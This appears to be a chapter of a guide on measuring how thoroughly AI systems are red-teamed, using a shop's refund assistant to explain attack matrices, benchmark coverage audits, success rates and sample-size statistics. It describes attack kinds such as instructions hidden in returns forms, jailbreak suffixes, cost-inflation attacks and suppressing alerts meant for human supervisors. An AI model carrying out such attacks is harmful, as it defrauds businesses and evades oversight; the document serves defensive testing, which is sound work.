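It is harder to decide how independent the testers should be. Developers know where their system is weak, but they tend to try the attacks they considered when they built it. Outsiders are freer to report bad news but know less about refunds. For tier 3, the shop could pair an outside tester with one of its fraud investigators, who has seen how real customers cheat.

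### Repair and retest

When testers find a flaw, the owner repairs it and the testers test it again. The retest should include variations on the original attack, because a filter that blocks the exact message the testers reported might let through a paraphrase. It should also include honest requests, in case the repair has made the assistant refuse refunds that the policy allows.

The coverage figure can discourage owners from repairing their systems. A repair is often a material change, in which case the system stops counting as tested until someone retests it, while a system whose owner ignores the testers' report still counts. The testing team can remove this perverse incentive by booking the retest as part of the original job and setting a deadline after which a test with serious unrepaired findings stops counting.

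OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, a project for turning known abuses of agents into automatic tests, also warns that small changes to prompts, permissions or approval steps can silently reintroduce security failures. If the shop saves each successful attack as a test, it can rerun every test whenever a developer edits the assistant. These reruns guard against known flaws but do not replace searching for new ones.

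### Setting the minimum beforehand

OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to define minimum coverage before they start: which layers they will test, how deeply, and with how large a set of attacks. It also tells them to report untested categories explicitly, because "coverage gaps are findings". Without a minimum, testers who run out of time can describe whatever they finished as the scope. Their report would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell what was missing.

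Suppose the shop plans to test all four layers of the refund assistant, but the company that hosts it refuses permission to attack the infrastructure. The report should list infrastructure as untested, give the reason, and name someone responsible for resolving it. Under the sample tiers, the assistant does not yet count as adequately tested. The shop may still accept the risk and launch it, but recording the infrastructure test as complete would hide that risk from the next reader.

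Marking a layer "not applicable" needs a written reason too. A system with one agent has no messages between agents to forge, so leaving out that layer is reasonable. An exemption is more doubtful for an assistant that "only reads trusted documents", since someone has to check who can edit them.

### Two guides to the work

An organisation can take its tests from published guides. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, first published in November 2025, lists 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. They cover prompt injection (slipping instructions into what a model reads), stolen models, biased content and users' over-reliance on AI, among other problems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers only agents and groups its tests into 12 categories of threat.

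Checking whether a system can explain its decisions is useful, but it should not count as adversarial testing because it does not try to make the system fail. OWASP's list includes checks like this, so an organisation could complete a sizeable share of it without attempting any attacks.

The agent guide (Huang, 2025) covers permissions and oversight in more depth. In some of its tests, an agent receives temporary administrator rights and the tester checks whether it still has them after finishing the task. Other tests suppress or delay the alerts that should bring in a human supervisor. For the refund assistant, a tester might submit a suspicious £500 refund request while the manager who approves large payments is away, and see whether the system waits, asks someone else or pays.

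Neither guide is a complete standard for the shop. Huang excludes threat modelling, risk ranking and detailed repairs from the agent guide, and assumes that a dedicated expert team will carry out the tests. In many steps, the tester must also decide what counts as a pass, for example whether a system escalates an unanswered alert "appropriately". The shop would have to replace that word with a time limit and a named person. The OWASP guide includes threat modelling, but OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project. For the refund assistant, the shop could take the permission and oversight tests from the agent guide and the data-leak tests from the OWASP guide.

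### When a supplier's test counts

If ten of the shop's assistants run on one vendor's model, and the vendor has already spent months attacking it, repeating all of that work for each assistant would be wasteful. The vendor's test can reasonably count towards the model-reasoning layer if it covered the version the shop uses, included attacks that matter to the shop, and produced a report detailed enough to check. A statement that the model "underwent extensive red teaming" isn't enough, because it doesn't show which version was tested, which attacks were tried, or what the results were.

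Even a good vendor report covers only the model, and *Mind the Gap* showed that attacks can have different results inside a larger assistant. A vendor also has no reason to test whether its model will break the shop's policy by sending a gift card to an outside email address. The shop should therefore credit the vendor's testing to the model component in its inventory, not to the ten assistants as a whole.

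If the shop instead buys a finished helpdesk assistant, the supplier can test the tools, filters and infrastructure together, which leaves the shop less to test. The shop still has to test whatever it changed, such as which orders the assistant can read. It should also check whether the supplier attacked the product with the settings the shop uses, because the supplier may have tested it with refunds disabled.

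### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties that bear on adversarial testing, and neither defines an adequate test. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. It lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but does not mention red teaming or specify how many attacks to test. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider chooses beforehand to suit the system's purpose.

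The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery. The refund assistant would probably fall outside both groups. If the shop bought a recruitment tool, Article 15 would apply mainly to the company that supplied it.

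Article 55 is more explicit about attacks. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art protocols, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duty began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

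The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. It lists red teaming as one of several evaluation methods, and its signatories commit to using independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator is available. This is closer to a standard for testers than anything in Article 55, but it concerns large-scale risks from the model, so the shop would learn little from it about its gift cards.

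The Act does not guarantee that the shop will see the results, either. Model providers must give documentation to companies that build on their models, but this need not include adversarial test results. They describe that testing more fully in a file for regulators. The shop would have to ask for the evidence in its contract.

### Checklists and open-ended testing

Before these guides existed, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared industry cases and research papers in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They found that exercises differed in their purpose, their targets, who the testers were and what happened to the results, and that the purpose was often vague. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre, a show of protection that provides little of it.

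Standards bodies have since filled part of the gap. AISVS turns general advice into numbered requirements, and in 2025 ISO and IEC published TS 42119-2, a technical specification on testing AI systems. Two companies can now refer to the same list, but they can still differ widely in how skilled their testers are and how long they spend testing. Huang also describes some of the agent guide's methods as emerging practices rather than established standards.

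The main argument for a fixed standard is that it makes systems easier to compare. Participants at CSET's workshop wanted greater transparency about red teaming, and CSET argues that it would be valuable to be able to say one system was red-teamed well compared with another. This requires some tests in common. Common tests matter even more for a coverage figure, because a count of 40 systems tested in 40 different ways has no clear meaning.

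*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the experience of Microsoft's AI red team and argues against relying on a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. It distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking because new kinds of system can fail in ways that existing benchmarks do not measure. In one product that processed video, the team found an outdated component that could let an attacker send requests from inside the company's network, a flaw that no set of hostile prompts would have found.

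An ordinary scan for old software might also have found the component, which weakens this example as evidence for open-ended testing. The flaw was on a conventional security checklist, though not an AI one. For this reason, OWASP AI Exchange now advises teams to combine AI red teaming with conventional security testing. Attacks made of permitted steps are harder for any checklist to catch. A customer might change the delivery address on an order, wait for the parcel, then claim that it went to the wrong house and collect a refund. Each tool would pass its own test, so finding the combination takes a tester who thinks about how to defraud this particular shop.

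Open-ended testing has its own weakness because outsiders cannot tell whether it was done well. If a tester finds nothing in a week, the system may be strong or the tester may be unimaginative. An organisation that counted only open-ended work would again have to rely on the tester's word.

An organisation can use both fixed tests and open-ended testing if each has a separate purpose. The fixed tests determine whether a system counts as covered. In tier 3, the standard also reserves time for open-ended testing. An auditor checks that skilled people spent that time testing and kept a log, but doesn't score them on how many flaws they found. When the testers discover a new attack, the organisation adds it to the fixed tests.

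Each addition makes the standard harder to meet, so coverage could fall even if the amount of testing doesn't. OWASP handles a similar problem in AISVS by locking each published version and advising people to cite the version number with every requirement. The shop could likewise report "75% under version 2" and introduce a new version once a year, giving the figure under both the old and new versions at each changeover. It should not wait for the next version to try a serious new attack on systems that may be vulnerable.

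## Measuring which kinds of attack were tried

The shop's standard for a high-risk system such as the refund assistant requires testers to attack every layer and input channel, but it doesn't list the attacks. Two teams could both meet it and have little in common in what they tried. Attack coverage compares their work with a defined list:

attack coverage = (attack types tried) ÷ (attack types on the list that apply to the system)

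The figure describes one system, so an organisation with 40 systems has 40 of them. Its meaning depends on the list.

### From a list to a matrix

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes its two main units as tactics (an attacker's goals at each stage) and techniques (the methods for achieving them). According to Akto, a security vendor, the November 2025 version had 16 tactics and about 84 techniques. Some of these give a tester little to do, such as the reconnaissance tactic, which covers what an attacker finds out about the shop before approaching its assistant.

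OWASP (2026) has a much shorter list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, and published its latest edition in August. SC Media reports that prompt injection ranks first, ahead of leaks of sensitive information and systems with too much freedom to act. The other seven risks are supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, unlimited use of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, flaws in embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for searching), and unsafe handling of the model's output.

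Security teams use the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications as a coverage checklist, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, but its entries are too uneven for a percentage to mean much. Prompt injection is one entry, but the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis used in *AutoPI* divides it into 34 techniques. Another entry, misinformation, can occur without an attacker. A team could report 100% coverage after trying one injected instruction and one example of each other entry. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agentic applications. The August guide maps its entries to the agentic list and to ATLAS, which should help teams that must report the same test under several lists.

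A flat list also hides the fact that one technique can serve several goals. A tester who hides an instruction in a returns form to get a refund learns little about whether the same trick would reveal another customer's address. A matrix of goals against techniques gives each pairing its own cell. A small one for the refund assistant might look like this:

| Attacker's goal | Lying or pleading | Coded or foreign-language text | Instruction hidden in a returns form | Altering the model as it runs |
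|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get an unapproved refund | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not applicable |
| See another customer's order | Tested | Untested | Untested | Not applicable |
| Run up the shop's model bill | Untested | Untested | Untested | Not applicable |

The last column does not apply because the vendor hosts the model, and neither customers nor the shop's staff can alter it. That leaves nine cells. Testers have tried the attacks in four of them, so attack coverage is 44%. If the testers counted "not applicable" as done, they would report seven out of 12, or 58%. "Tested" means only that someone tried the attack, not that the assistant resisted it.

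### An audit of public benchmarks

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, built a larger matrix and used it in May 2026 to check what public benchmarks cover. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to extract the attacks named in 932 research papers from 2023 to 2026. After merging duplicates, they sorted the remaining 2,521 attacks into a list of 507 entries, made up of 430 attack types and 77 methods of generating attacks. The papers supplied examples for 401 entries, and the researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning.

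Merging duplicates mattered because one attack can have many names. The researchers found 29 names for GCG, an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to a request. A testing team that logged each name separately could count this one attack 29 times.

The matrix has four rows, adapted from STRIDE, an established checklist for threat modelling. The first row is for attacks that succeed when the model writes something harmful, and the second is for attacks that succeed when it takes an action. An abusive reply from the refund assistant would go in the first row and an unauthorised gift card in the second. The six columns group attacks by the defence they get past. Each number in the table below is a count of entries. The letters H, I and A mark cells that HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover, and an asterisk means partial coverage.

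| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images and audio | Instructions in outside data | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 H* | 108 H | 125 H | 53 H* | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 I, A | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 I, A | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench uses 18 attack methods to draw harmful content out of a model. InjecAgent, with 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo, with 629, hide instructions in data that an agent reads. Together the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. In the paper's mapping, only HarmBench covers four of these cells, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the other two, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the three benchmarks occupy non-overlapping cells. Three more benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) add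 no new cells.

The 25% depends on how the researchers counted. They gave a benchmark full credit for a cell if it used at least five methods there or had a dedicated set of tests, and partial credit for one to four methods. Without the two cells with partial credit, coverage falls to four out of 24, or 17%. Counting entries instead of cells raises it to about 80%, because the benchmarks cover the cells that researchers have studied most. That 80% is generous, since it credits HarmBench with all 53 entries for images and audio based on two methods.

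Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since a cell may have few entries only because few people have studied it. This is reasonable, but giving every cell equal weight is also a judgement. The shop would probably care more about hijacked tools than about harmful output, although harmful output accounts for 377 of the 507 entries.

None of the six benchmarks tests any attack in the bottom row. The paper cites one attack that made models use up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text that vendors charge for) while still answering correctly. Another attack cut a service to 1% of its normal capacity with five requests a minute. These benchmarks check what a model writes or does, so they would pass a refund assistant that gave the right answer at 46 times the cost. To detect the problem, a test has to record tokens, time and money.

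The benchmarks also cover none of the "model internals" column. The shop has no access to the vendor's model, but only six of the 507 entries need access to a model's weights or hardware. It should therefore decide what is inapplicable one attack at a time, rather than mark the whole column "not applicable". For example, one attack in this column uses a specially chosen prefix to fool a router, a program that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Researchers used this attack to raise costs up to eightfold on one commercial service.

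Iyer and colleagues had two experts review 200 of Gemini's classifications, and the experts judged 92.0% correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 87.4% to 95.0%. When the experts separately classified 115 attacks, they agreed on the cell for 86.1% and on the exact entry for 70.4%. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, agreed with Gemini on the row for 94.5% of the 200 attacks and on the cell for 80.5%. In 13 papers that an expert read, Gemini had found 76 of 85 attacks and had extracted nothing that wasn't an attack. These are good results for a research dataset, but they mean that two careful teams could fill in the same matrix somewhat differently.

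The table has at least one error of this kind. It has no entries for stealing information through instructions in outside data, yet InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test that. A zero in the table is therefore weak evidence that no such attack exists.

The papers came from a single database, which held only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers that an independent survey cited, although the list already included the techniques from the other 18. The researchers left out attacks on training, such as poisoned data. They also left out private test suites, which may fill more cells. All six benchmarks date from 2023 or 2024, so the 25% does not measure everything available in 2026.

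All four authors work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI testing and could benefit from a finding that free benchmarks leave gaps. They have released their data, and anyone can check the main result by reading the benchmarks' documentation. Whatever the exact percentage, running these public benchmarks would not show the shop whether a customer could run up its bill.

### Attacks tried and attacks that worked

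Researchers who build automated attackers often use "coverage" for a different quantity, the share of attack types (or kinds of harm) for which attacks succeeded. "Success coverage" is a clearer name for this. Suppose testers try all ten attack types on a list against the refund assistant, and six work. Attack coverage is 100% and success coverage is 60%. After the shop makes repairs, the testers try all ten again and only one works. Attack coverage is still 100%, but success coverage has improved by falling to 10%.

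Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, use success coverage. Their attack model receives a description of a forbidden category of content, such as violent crimes, and writes thousands of prompts to draw it out of a target model. They define coverage as:

coverage = (1 ÷ *PL*) × Σ<sub>*p*</sub> Σ<sub>*l*</sub> [*x<sub>p,l</sub>* > *N*]

Here *P* is the number of categories, *L* is the number of languages, and *x<sub>p,l</sub>* is the number of distinct prompts that succeeded for category *p* in language *l*. The square bracket equals 1 if that number exceeds the threshold *N*, and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 attempts and *N* = 1,000, a category counts as covered if more than 10% of attempts succeed. If 900 prompts succeeded, the category would count as uncovered, although the model's owner would be unlikely to consider the model safe.

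Hu and colleagues point out that higher coverage means either a better attacker or a less safe target, and their results include both cases. They first sent the same English prompts to several models. The attack covered nine of 14 categories (64.3%) on Meta's Llama 3.1 and 11 of 14 (78.6%) on Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, suggesting that Llama was the safest of the three. They then trained the attack model on prompts that had worked against the smaller Llama 3.1 model, and coverage of that model rose to 13 of 14 (92.9%), although Llama itself had not changed.

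*AutoPI* sets a lower bar, counting a technique as covered after a single success anywhere in the benchmark:

coverage = (techniques with at least one successful injection) ÷ (techniques in the taxonomy)

Damianakis and Psounis reached 31 of the 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, while the best of three rival attackers reached 22. Damianakis and Psounis reached only nine against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model from Anthropic. *AutoPI* works through every technique in the taxonomy until one succeeds, so attack coverage should have been close to complete for both models. The difference is partly due to method, since the researchers used 97 scenarios for Haiku instead of 946 and applied a stricter rule when labelling successes against it. But they also succeeded in only six of those 97 scenarios, which left few successes to label.

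Success coverage can also rise as the attack success rate (here, the share of scenarios the attacker broke) falls. With up to 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen, one version of *AutoPI* kept reworking a strong opening attack and broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the version that worked through the whole taxonomy broke 42.9% using 31. A developer who wants varied examples for training a defence might prefer the second version.

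"Coverage" can mean the kinds of attack that were tried or the kinds that succeeded, which can mislead anyone who reads a supplier's report. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports "full category coverage" of GPT-OSS-20B, meaning that the testing found failures in all six of its categories. A buyer could easily take the phrase as reassurance. The shop should ask any supplier that quotes a coverage figure whether it counts attempted attacks or successful ones.

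### Combining the ingredients of an attack

A real attack involves more than a goal and a technique. The shop might also vary the input channel, the language and the point in the conversation where the attack begins. With four options for each of these five factors, there are 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations, too many to try by hand.

Software testers deal with this problem by covering every pair of options instead of every full combination. Suppose there are only three factors with two options each, which makes eight combinations. Four tests are enough to include every pair:

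| Test | Goal | Channel | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund | Chat | English |
| 2 | Refund | Returns form | French |
| 3 | Customer data | Chat | French |
| 4 | Customer data | Returns form | English |

The tests cover every pairing of goal with channel, goal with language, and channel with language. They would still miss an attack that works only when someone seeks a refund through a returns form in English, because that attack depends on all three factors.

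*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid *t*-way combinations that appear in a set of tests, where *t* is 2 for pairs and 3 for triples. A combination is valid if it can occur. A set of tests that includes every valid *t*-way combination is a covering array, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

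The five-factor case needs only 16 tests. There are ten ways to choose two factors out of five, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of options, so there are 160 pairs in total. Each test contains ten pairs, one for each choice of two factors. Sixteen tests therefore have room for exactly 160 pairs, and it is possible to arrange them so that no pair appears twice. The saving shrinks if the shop wants to cover larger combinations:

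| Combinations covered in full | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 16 |
| Every triple | 64 |
| Every set of four options | 256 |
| Every full combination | 1,024 |

The 16 tests that cover every pair include only 160 of the 640 triples, or 25%.

The argument for testing only small combinations of factors comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real programs in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of failures. Even for ordinary software, these results do not justify testing only pairs. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption for attacks on language models.

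A language model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time, whereas ordinary refund code usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input. Testing a combination once is therefore not enough to show how the model will respond to it. The options being combined are also less well defined. "Pays by card" has one fixed meaning in ordinary code, but a customer can plead urgency in many ways, and perhaps only one of them works.

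Attackers also combine techniques on purpose and can look for combinations that the testers left out, which is seldom how software bugs arise. Damianakis and Psounis note that the median injection template in one curated collection uses three techniques. An attack like this that also depends on the right goal and the right channel has five ingredients, and a test set that covers every pair would probably miss it.

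The guarantee also depends on how testers divide an attack into factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. Suppose testers alter both the image and the question, using three kinds of alteration at three strengths for each. If they treat the image and the question as two factors with nine options each, 100% pairwise coverage takes 9 × 9 = 81 tests. If they treat kind and strength as separate factors, they have four factors with three options each, and can truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage after nine tests.

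A covering array is a sensible way for the shop to spread 16 tests across many possibilities, and probably better than letting a tester choose 16 favourites. But applying the 90% figure to the result would require evidence on how many factors language-model failures usually involve.

### How the percentage can mislead

Merging or splitting categories changes attack coverage without any new testing. In the audit's matrix, the three main benchmarks cover six of 24 cells, or 25%. Merging the columns to count only targets would give three out of four, or 75%, and merging the rows to count only techniques would give five out of six, or 83%. Splitting a row or column can raise the percentage, although Iyer and colleagues write that it can only lower it. If they divided the harmful-output row into violent content and everything else, and HarmBench covered the same four columns in both, coverage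 would rise to ten out of 30, or 33%.

Published lists change in similar ways. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced that ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, had split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into two. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), to about 84 that November. If a team had tried 60 of the original 66, its coverage would have fallen from 91% to 71% in two months. MITRE (2026) has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases. The shop can deal with this by giving the list's version beside the percentage, as it already does for its testing standard. It should also prevent system owners from changing the categories that others use to judge them.

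The table has no cell for attacks that nobody has thought of. Lists of attacks grow partly through incidents. For example, MITRE (2026) studied OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and mapped the attacks it found to ATLAS. Until new attacks are added to the list, the organisation can keep an "unlisted" row for those its testers discover in open-ended work. This row should hold descriptions and no percentage, because nobody knows how many unlisted attacks there are.

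A new attack that fits a cell may be easier to overlook than one that doesn't. Iyer and colleagues judged that 1,133 of their 2,521 attacks were new when the papers introduced them, and most of these share an entry with other attacks. One entry, for altered images, holds 126. If the shop marks a cell "tested" in January and someone publishes a better attack of the same type in June, the cell will still be marked "tested". Each cell should therefore record which attacks the testers used and when.

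A single weak attempt can also fill a cell. The version of *AutoPI* that worked through the taxonomy had succeeded with 24 techniques after 100 attempts per scenario and 31 after 529, so a tester who stopped at 100 would have wrongly judged seven techniques harmless. It never succeeded with emotional appeals, but one of its rivals did. Between them, *AutoPI* and the three rivals made all 34 techniques work against Qwen. A result of "tested, no failure found" may therefore depend as much on the tester as on the system.

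The audit's distinction between full and partial coverage is a useful start. The shop could require several different methods and a minimum number of attempts for each cell, and count only cells that meet both requirements in the numerator. If the testers had sent only one coded message asking for a refund, that cell in the shop's small matrix would become "partly tested", and attack coverage would drop from four out of nine to three out of nine, or 33%.

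## How many attempts are enough, and estimating what was missed

Arithmetic can help an organisation choose a minimum number of attempts for each type of attack, though not the other parts of test depth, such as the testers' hours, skill and access. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the refund assistant might refuse the same message 50 times and pay on the 51st.

Suppose a particular lie gets a system to issue an unapproved refund once in every 1,000 attempts, on average. Each attempt fails with probability 0.999, so the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%. A tester who tries the lie 100 times therefore has only about a 10% chance of seeing it work. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 attempts.

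### When every attempt fails

Testers don't know the true success rate, so they have to work backwards from their results. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any *p* that gives this outcome less than a 5% chance. The upper bound is the *p* that gives it exactly 5%:

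(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 failed attempts, the upper bound is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a rate above 1% would produce at least one success in over 95% of such tests.

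Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to public collections of attack prompts. If a model resists all 520 prompts in AdvBench, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, also calculates how often a test would find nothing even though the attacks do work:

| True success rate | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
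|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The refund assistant might face 100,000 hostile attempts a year. If the success rate were at the 1% bound, 1,000 of them would work, and at £100 each the shop would lose £100,000. To lower the bound to one expected success a year, testers would need about 300,000 attempts with no successes. Even if the true rate were one in 100,000, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the year's attempts works.

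The shop might accept a few wrong refunds, but even one success by the stalker in its threat model, who wants a customer's address, could be too many. The number of attempts should therefore depend on the attacker's goal as well as the type of attack.

### What counts as one attempt

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, and testers often send many versions of one message. If the assistant resists "my manager approved this", it will probably resist a close paraphrase too, so the paraphrase adds little information. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

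effective attempts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of messages in each family of paraphrases, and *ρ* (rho) measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose testers send 25 versions of each of 20 lies, or 500 messages in total, and *ρ* is 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the test is equivalent to about 147 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the families for the final figure.

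Published results can leave it unclear whether a failure rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The report described 328 attack prompts with five responses to each, and four prompts led to a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt. Users receive responses, however, and the rate per response can't be calculated because the report didn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640.

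In an adaptive attack, an expert might send 100 messages, each based on the last reply. Kaur counts these as one attempt because the messages depend on one another. Three failed attacks of this kind give an upper bound of 63% on the success rate, using the exact formula (3 ÷ *n* is accurate only for larger *n*).

That bound leaves out how good the testers are, so it can make skilled testers seem almost worthless. Kaur gives an invented example of a campaign that breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. Because it fails against 10% of weak systems and 90% of strong ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. Fixed prompts that work 0.1% of the time on weak systems and 0.05% on strong ones would need to fail about 4,400 times to cut the odds as much. If the campaign broke 85% of strong systems instead of 10%, a failure would cut the odds by only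 a third.

To know which kind of campaign it has, a team must try the campaign on a system with a known weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control. The shop could copy the refund assistant, remove the approval check from the copy and see how often its testers notice that the check is missing. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build reference models that could serve this purpose, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

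### Attack success rates

When some attempts succeed, testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeeded under a stated procedure. The two rates can differ widely. If testers make 50 attempts at each of 20 goals, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 12 goals, the rate is 4% per attempt and 60% per goal.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. In one study they re-examined, a new attack on Meta's Llama 2 had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for the older GCG attack. This doesn't show which attack is better, because the new attack drew 392 responses for each goal and used the most promising one, while GCG had a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working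 at least once in 392 attempts.

They also measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent each of 160 plain requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with its word choice set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the original study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact, but much of that attack's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of attempts.

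The judge that scores the responses causes errors of its own, because it can miss real successes and flag harmless responses:

measured rate = true rate × (share of successes caught) + (1 − true rate) × (share of failures wrongly flagged)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. On the first, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much weaker, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

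Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, when judged by fixed rules, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

Sometimes the goals are also badly chosen. Ten of the 160 requests were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the policy and found one that would clearly break it if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. A model that answered the harmless ones would have a higher attack success rate without being any less safe.

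The shop can avoid some of these problems because its database shows whether the assistant paid a refund, so no judge has to interpret the reply. It still needs to publish the goals, the attempts allowed for each and the model's settings with any rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt testers who only want to show that a flaw exists. A tester who obtains one unapproved gift card has found a real problem, whatever the rate.

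### Failures seen exactly once

Testers who have found several kinds of failure want to know whether there are more. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares them to ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest and wonder how many species they missed. Each test is like a captured insect, and each kind of behaviour or failure is like a species. Böhme hypothesises that the rare species in a sample contain information about those not yet found.

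Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts on the refund assistant and sort the failures into types, and 14 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

chance that the next attempt reveals a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ attempts = 14 ÷ 2,000 = 0.7%

To see why, suppose that one of the 2,000 attempts, chosen at random, had come last. It would have revealed a new type only if it showed a failure that no other attempt did, which is true of 14 attempts. The result, 14 in 2,000 or 0.7%, is a chance per attempt, not a count of missing types. One missing type that occurs seven times in 1,000 attempts would give 0.7%, and so would 70 missing types that each occur once in 10,000.

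*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical bound on the estimate's error that holds for any mix of common and rare types. For 2,000 attempts at 95% confidence, the bound is about 11 percentage points, so if the estimate is 0.7%, the true chance could be as high as 12%. The usual error is probably much smaller, but reporting 0.7% alone makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

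When testers find no failures, they can still use Good–Turing by counting kinds of behaviour, such as the order in which the assistant calls its tools. Any failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of a failure can't exceed the chance of seeing something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains this for ordinary programs. However, if 30 tool sequences each appear exactly once in 2,000 attempts without a failure, this method estimates an upper limit of 1.5% on the chance of failure. The rule of three gives 0.15%, so it is more useful here.

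The estimate depends on how testers sort failures into types. If an analyst merges the 14 types seen only once into seven broader types with two failures each, no type appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero. One workable rule is to count two failures as the same type if the same repair would stop both.

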